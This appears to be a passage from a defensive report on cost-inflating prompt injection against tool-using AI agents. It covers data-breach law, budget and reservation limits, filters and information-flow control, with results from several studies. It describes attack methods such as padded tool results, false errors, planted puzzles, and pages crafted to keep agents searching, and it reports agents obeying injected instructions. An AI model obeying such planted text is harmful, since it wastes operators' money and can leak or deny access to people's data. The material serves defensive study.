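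Guichet.lu's *Personal data breach*, a guide from Luxembourg's government, divides breaches into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and describes an availability breach as unauthorised or accidental loss of access to personal data, or its destruction. A company can have a personal data breach even if nobody outside it has seen any data. But a large bill isn't an availability breach, because it doesn't stop the people who need the data from accessing it.

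| What the cost attack does | Is it a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| Raises the bill while the agent keeps working | No, if nobody loses access to personal data or discloses it |
| Exhausts the budget of an agent that reads only public manuals | No, because no personal data is involved |
| Stops the help-desk agent, but staff can open customer records directly | Probably not, because the records are still available |
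| Stops the agent when it is the only way to reach customer records | Probably yes, as a loss of availability |
| Sends a customer's details to an outside service with no right to them | Yes, as a loss of confidentiality |
| Makes the agent read customer records that the task didn't need | Debatable |

The last case is hard because the agent had permission to read the records and the attacker never saw them. One could argue that the access was unauthorised because the company had approved it only for answering customers. A lawyer for the company would probably reply that the records stayed within the systems of the company and its usual provider.

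Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, stresses that the definition requires a breach of security. Processing personal data without a legal basis breaks the law, but isn't necessarily a data breach. Needless reading might instead violate the GDPR's requirement that organisations limit personal data to what they need for their purpose.

The definition also covers accidental loss, so it matters less whether the attacker intended harm. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, a researcher sent agents large attachments until their mail server stopped working. If a company's mail server failed this way, employees could lose access to messages full of personal data, whether the sender was malicious or had just emailed too many photographs.

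A company that has a personal data breach must normally notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If an exhausted budget cuts off access to records for three hours, a clinic whose staff can't see patients' allergies probably has to report it, but a shop whose staff can't see customers' newsletter preferences probably doesn't.

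## Budgets, stopping rules and filters

Most defences against cost-inflating injection limit how much an agent can spend on a run, because without a limit it can keep spending for as long as an attacker keeps it working. When the budget runs out, however, people can lose access to records they need. Other defences try to stop the injected text from influencing the agent.

### Limits between one model call and the next

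The host is the natural place for a limit because it assembles every input and controls whether the next model call is made. Injected text may cause the model to treat the task as unfinished, but it can't change a counter in the host's code. The host can limit the size of each tool result or of the whole context, the number of calls, or the money spent.

The table below applies these limits to the hostile help-desk ticket, which starts with 3,000 input tokens and adds 4,000 with each tool result. The price is again $3 per million input tokens without caching.

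| Limit | Calls | Input tokens | Cost | Compared with the benign ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 1,830,000 | $5.49 | 87× |
| Each result cut to 1,500 tokens | 30 | 742,500 | $2.23 | 35× |
| Context held to 20,000 tokens by dropping old results | 30 | 530,000 | $1.59 | 25× |
| Ten calls | 10 | 210,000 | $0.63 | 10× |
| Ten calls, and each result cut to 1,500 tokens | 10 | 97,500 | $0.29 | 4.6× |
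| 10 cents of spending, checked after each call | 4 | 36,000 | $0.11 | 1.7× |

Allowing ten calls instead of 30 removes almost nine tenths of the input, because the last calls in a run have the longest inputs.

Shortening results or dropping old ones makes each call cheaper and lets the run continue, but it may remove the passage that contained the answer. Limits on calls and spending end the run when they are reached, even if the agent hasn't finished.

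A limit on calls doesn't stop a planted puzzle from making the model reason for longer within one call, so the host also needs a limit on output. Khan warns that providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover, and recommends relying first on the provider's settings for reasoning effort. OpenAI's guide describes an output limit that does include reasoning, so developers should check how the limit works on each model they use.

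Limiting the number of turns doesn't necessarily make an injection less likely to succeed. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, gave GPT-4o-mini 20 office tasks and planted instructions in one of the tool results. The agent followed instructions in the first result in 60% of trials with a limit of three or five turns and in 65% with a limit of seven. It followed instructions in the second result in 20% of trials and in the third in 10%, under all three limits.

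Rashidi concludes that the turn limit wasn't a security control in this setting, where the attacks aimed to steal data, change permissions or delete files. Any of those takes only one tool call. A turn limit can limit the damage from a cost attack, because each extra turn adds to the bill. The hostile ticket would cost 6 cents with a limit of three calls and 32 cents with a limit of seven.

### Why a spending alert is not a limit

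After a spending alert goes out, the agent keeps running until someone stops it. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute. If its owner had received an alert at $1,000 and taken ten minutes to stop the agent, the company would have lost another $8,000.

Automatic cutoffs can also act too late. In the last row of the table, the fourth call raises the total from 6 cents to 11, and the host detects only afterwards that the run has passed 10 cents. A single call with a very long context and a lot of reasoning could overshoot by dollars. To prevent this, the host has to calculate a call's maximum cost before sending it.

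*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents within fixed permissions and budgets, distinguishes two ways to enforce those budgets. A preflight check rejects a call that wouldn't fit in the remaining budget, but sets no money aside. A reservation deducts the call's maximum cost before the host sends the call, then returns whatever wasn't used.

Reserving the cost of a call before making it matters when several agents share a budget. Suppose $1 is left and two subagents each want to make a call that costs 80 cents. If both check the balance at the same moment, both calls pass and the company pays $1.60. With reservations, the first call leaves 20 cents available and the host refuses the second.

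Khan reproduced this error in a test where agents delegated work. Software that didn't lock the shared budget overspent in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never did. Khan also wrote a Rust library that rejects the faulty version before the program can run, but with only one agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well.

Khan's default reservation method set aside four to six times what calls actually cost, so a host with $1 left might refuse a call that would have cost 20 cents. Counting the tokens exactly removed nearly all the excess but added one to two seconds to each call.

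### Tests of four limits together

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the cost of retained tool results, tested four kinds of limit together at three settings. The host checks all four limits before it returns a tool result to the model.

| What the host limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per run | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
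| Growth in input from one call to the next | 5,000 tokens, or 2× the first call | 10,000 tokens, or 3× the first call | 50,000 tokens, or 10× the first call |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Spending per run | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth rule ignores increases of up to 2,000 tokens so that a run with a very short first call doesn't trigger it immediately. Other rules limit the number of tool calls per turn and per run.

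Zhang and colleagues replayed the records of 41 multi-turn attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at every setting. At the moderate setting, the growth limit was almost always the first to trigger. When the researchers turned it off, the other limits still stopped the attacks, but for five of the six types this happened two to four turns later, after 4 to 15 times as much of the attack had got through.

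Because a recorded attack can't adapt to a defence, Zhang and colleagues also constructed attack sequences using knowledge of the thresholds. Most were designed to avoid the growth limit. Other limits caught these, and the most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents before it was stopped. The limits ended 23 of 25 live attacks before the next model call. The other two ended earlier because the provider rejected the request as too large.

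The hostile ticket shows why one rule isn't enough. Each result adds only 4,000 tokens, so the moderate growth limit would never trigger, but the 10-cent spending limit would end the run after four calls. The strict setting would be a mistake for this help desk because the benign ticket needs 21,000 input tokens and the strict limit is 20,000.

At the moderate setting, the growth limit triggered on only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. But the limit on consecutive turns interrupted all 60 runs of long harmless workflows, which had 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that a long series of turns counts against the agent only if its context is also growing abnormally. None of the 60 runs broke the new rule, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the spending limit, which they hadn't changed, stopped seven of the 60 harmless runs.

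### Shortening the history

Padding can't accumulate if the host keeps only what the agent still needs from earlier tool results, but it is hard to know what the agent will need. In another part of their experiment on retained history, Zhang and colleagues used 12 tasks in which every tool result contained a fact required for the final answer. When the host deleted older results, the agent completed 2 of the 12 tasks on each of two models. With summaries, it completed 10 on one model and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history. Keeping the full history cost 29% to 33% more than summarising it.

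These tasks suited the method because the important fields were known before the software wrote the summaries. A supplier's warranty terms, however, are ordinary prose, in which a program can't easily tell an important exception from padding. A model could write the summary instead, but the company would pay for another call, and the attacker's text could influence the summary.

### Safeguards in public MCP code

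Few MCP projects contain limits like these. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects to them. They found at least one of the four kinds of safeguard in 17 repositories, or 18%. Nine limited repeated calls, seven limited the rate of requests or growth, five limited the amount of text, and one limited spending, but none had all four safeguards.

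The audit shows that a developer who connects an agent to a public MCP server shouldn't expect the server to limit the bill. It doesn't show that 82% of agents are unprotected, because most of these projects provide tools, and a tool's author can't see or control what a customer's host spends on its model. The audit also couldn't detect limits that a company sets when it installs the software.

### Budgets tied to verified progress

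A fixed budget applies the same limit to an agent that is nearly finished and one that is stuck in a loop. Zhang and colleagues tried raising the limit as the agent made progress. They gave Mistral Small 4 a set of 24 tasks, each with ten milestones that the host could check. One policy limited every run to 10 cents. The other started each run at the same limit, then raised it to 13 cents and then 16 as the host confirmed milestones.

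| | Fixed limit of 10 cents | Limit rises with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Average cost per run | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |
| Cost per completed task | 18 cents | 12 cents |

The fixed limit stopped nine runs, all of them after the ninth of ten milestones. It saved a little money on each run but wasted what the company had already spent on those nine, so each completed task cost about 50% more. The comparison doesn't show that checking progress helped, because a fixed limit of 16 cents might have done just as well on these harmless tasks. Checking should have an advantage under attack, when a stalled run would never qualify for the extra money.

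Chen and colleagues develop this idea much further in *Bounded Autonomy*, published in November 2026. Suppose a customer asks a help desk to refund a faulty router. Their system would handle the request roughly like this:

1. Before the run, the host divides the task into fixed subtasks, such as finding the order, checking that it qualifies and issuing the refund. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones.
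2. Each subtask gets a token budget once. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't bring a new one.
3. Before each model call, the host reserves the most the call could use, and afterwards it returns the rest.
4. The host checks the company's own records to see whether the agent has completed the subtask. A statement by the agent or a tool that the work is done doesn't count.
5. If it is complete, the host opens the next subtask and passes on a short list of facts instead of the conversation.

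To set the budgets, Chen and colleagues measured how many tokens successful runs needed without an attack. A run's budget must be larger than the number of tokens it finally uses, because the host must be able to reserve the maximum for every call. For example, the benign ticket, treated as one subtask, uses 22,100 tokens in all. Before its fourth and last call, it has used 14,100, and the host must reserve 7,500 for the input and up to 16,000 for the output, the allowance Chen and colleagues gave one of their models. A budget below 37,600 tokens would therefore stop the run before that call.

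The host then takes a high estimate from many such runs and adds 2%:

budget = 1.02 × the larger of (estimated need, maximum for the first call)

When a subtask runs out of money or gets stuck, the host freezes it and may then retry it with a fresh context that leaves out suspect material. Retries draw on a separate recovery allowance, which is 10% of the run's total budget and covers at most three attempts. This allowance is never refilled. If each failure added more money, an attacker could raise the bill by causing failures.

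Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, phone companies and banks. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no budgets, progress checks or recovery. Without an attack, the defence made little difference. On a Qwen model both agents completed 76% of tasks with almost the same number of tokens. On a DeepSeek model the defended agent completed 86% and the other 83%.

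The table shows the strongest version of each attack on the Qwen model. The undefended agent used about 179,000 tokens per task when nobody attacked it.

| Attack | Tokens, undefended | Tokens, defended | Reduction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Up to four blocks of text added to the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% undefended, 43% defended |
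| Up to four false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% undefended, 48% defended |

The defence kept token use at roughly the same level in all three cases, so the reductions differ mainly because the attacks raised the undefended agent's use by different amounts. Four false errors raised it by only 22%, which left little for the defence to reduce. A malicious tool that returned errors indefinitely would better test the budgets.

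The elaborate parts of the system may also account for less of the largest saving than it seems. A host that simply cut off long tool results might have stopped most of that attack, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare their system with such a host.

Across all attack strengths, the defended agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery allowance and 21% to 31% without it. Without the allowance, the budgets would have saved tokens mostly by making the agent fail.

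All this works only if the host can check that a task is complete. A refund appears in the order records, so an attacker who controls a web page can't fake it. The question about two suppliers' warranties has no such record, so the host could check that the answer contains a number and names a document, but not that the agent was right to stop looking for a newer document. For open-ended research, the company has to rely on fixed limits or a person's judgement.

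### What filters catch

A filter checks text before it reaches the model, or checks the agent's next action, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Filters are most useful against text that is out of place, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions or an unrelated puzzle in a product manual. Removing this text prevents the waste, while a budget only limits it.

Filters that look for urgent or commanding words miss injections with plainer wording. In Rashidi's tests, the agent followed the injected instructions in 60% of trials when they claimed special authority and in 25% when they were worded neutrally. Each wording had 20 trials, so the gap could be due to chance, but 25% is still a high rate for text without the words these filters look for.

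Rashidi also noticed that the agent tended to comply when the planted request resembled its task. When asked to find and summarise a financial report, it agreed to send the report to a supposed regulator, but it never agreed to add a secret recipient to a thank-you note. The study didn't vary this resemblance separately from other features of the tasks, so resemblance may not explain the difference. If it does, agents would probably comply with cost attacks too, because a request to check a newer warranty schedule is almost indistinguishable from the original task.

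Some filters restrict the agent's tools instead of what it reads. In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 injections succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4o. When a model first removed the tools that the user's task didn't require, the number fell to 20. This filter works if the attacker wants the agent to send an email during a task that involves no email. But an attacker who wants forty searches needs only the search tool, which the filter has to leave in place.

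A filter that blocks plausible requests would also block many honest documents. Suppose one page in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 90% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 pages, it flags 90 hostile pages and 1,998 honest ones. About 96% of the pages it blocks are honest, and some of those honest pages will contain the answer the agent needs.

If the filter is a model, the company also pays to run every page through it. Screening a 25,000-token page costs 20 cents at $8 per million tokens, so the host should shorten long results before screening them, and probably use a cheaper model.

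Rashidi suggests reducing this expense by screening only the first tool result, which accounted for 12 of the 18 successful injections in the main experiment. That would be a poor choice against cost attacks, because an attacker who controls a tool can return a short, harmless result first and put the injection in later ones.

### Information-flow control

In information-flow control, software outside the model labels each piece of data by where it came from and who may see it, then uses the labels to decide which tool calls to allow. It doesn't try to recognise malicious text. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, can refuse an important action, such as a payment, if untrusted text may have influenced the decision to take it.

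FIDES stores untrusted results outside the main model's context so that it doesn't have to refuse everything after the first web page. The main model receives only a name for each result, which it can pass to another tool. When a task depends on the contents, the main model can query a second model that has no tools. The host can restrict the reply to yes or no, which leaves no room for an attacker's instructions.

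When FIDES enforced its rules, Costa and colleagues judged that none of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, really succeeded. FIDES also completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. With GPT-4o, it completed 41% to 59% of tasks in four simulated workplaces, while the ordinary agent completed 70% to 99%. The gap was smaller with o1, a stronger model at the time, and current models would probably narrow it further.

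The protection against cost attacks is partial. Keeping a padded document out of the main context stops the host from resending it on every call. If the user's request fixes the steps in advance, as when someone asks for three emails to be forwarded, a planted note can't add more steps.

The warranty question is different because the agent has to read one document to know whether it needs another. Suppose it asks the second model whether a page refers to newer terms, and accepts only a yes or no. An attacker can write the page so that the answer is yes every time, which keeps the agent searching even though a one-word answer can't carry a command to email a stranger.

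The rules in those tests wouldn't have stopped forced retrieval either, because they didn't cover searching files or reading emails. They covered 27 tools, nearly all of which send, change, book or pay for something. If a developer extended them to searches, the agent might be unable to search again after reading its first untrusted page, which would make research impossible. Allowing a set number of searches after that point would be more practical. This would be a call limit that applies only to runs exposed to outsiders' text. Costa and colleagues say their system could be extended to check the whole sequence of actions, so it could enforce such a limit.

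FIDES also uses extra turns and tokens each time it questions the second model, and Costa and colleagues had not tried to make this efficient.

### When a run reaches its limit

The main objection to any cap is that an attack can then leave a task unfinished instead of running up a large bill. An attacker who wants to disrupt a company may prefer the unfinished task, which also takes less work to cause. The objection matters little when the attacker is also the customer, since nobody needs to finish a hostile ticket. It matters much more when an honest user's agent reads a planted page, because the cap then stops that user from getting an answer they needed.

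Removing the cap doesn't guarantee an answer. The most expensive run in the OpenClaw experiments cost a dollar and still failed after its conversation outgrew the context window. An uncapped run may also use up a quota that other people's tasks depend on.

A well-chosen limit rarely affects legitimate work. If a help desk's ordinary tickets take four calls, a limit of ten leaves plenty of room. A request involving three years of invoices will exceed it, but the help desk can route such requests to a separate process with a larger budget. To choose a suitable limit, the company has to know what its ordinary runs look like, and a new research agent may not have any ordinary runs to go by.

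Instead of stopping abruptly, the host can also keep enough money for one last call and tell the model to answer with what it has. In the warranty example, the employee might learn that the published period is two years and that the agent couldn't confirm whether newer terms exist, which is more useful than an error message.

Handing the task to a person can cost more than the attack. If a support worker spends $5 worth of time on each ticket that reaches the ten-call limit, the total is $5.63, slightly more than the ticket would have cost without a limit. A short message asking the customer to describe one problem at a time would be much cheaper, and an honest customer could reply to it.

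If a model has to approve the agent's actions, an attacker may be able to slow that model too. The operator would then have to choose between letting actions proceed unchecked and halting the agent.

Besides limiting each run, operators need to limit total spending and decide who shares that limit. If a help desk had one monthly budget of $630, 1,000 hostile tickets of ten calls each would use it up and leave every customer without the agent. A daily allowance of $2 per customer account would stop the same attacker at the fourth ticket without affecting anyone else. But if a hostile ticket stays in the archive and the agent keeps retrieving it while helping other customers, the extra work counts against their allowances. The help desk would then cut off honest customers until someone found and removed the ticket.
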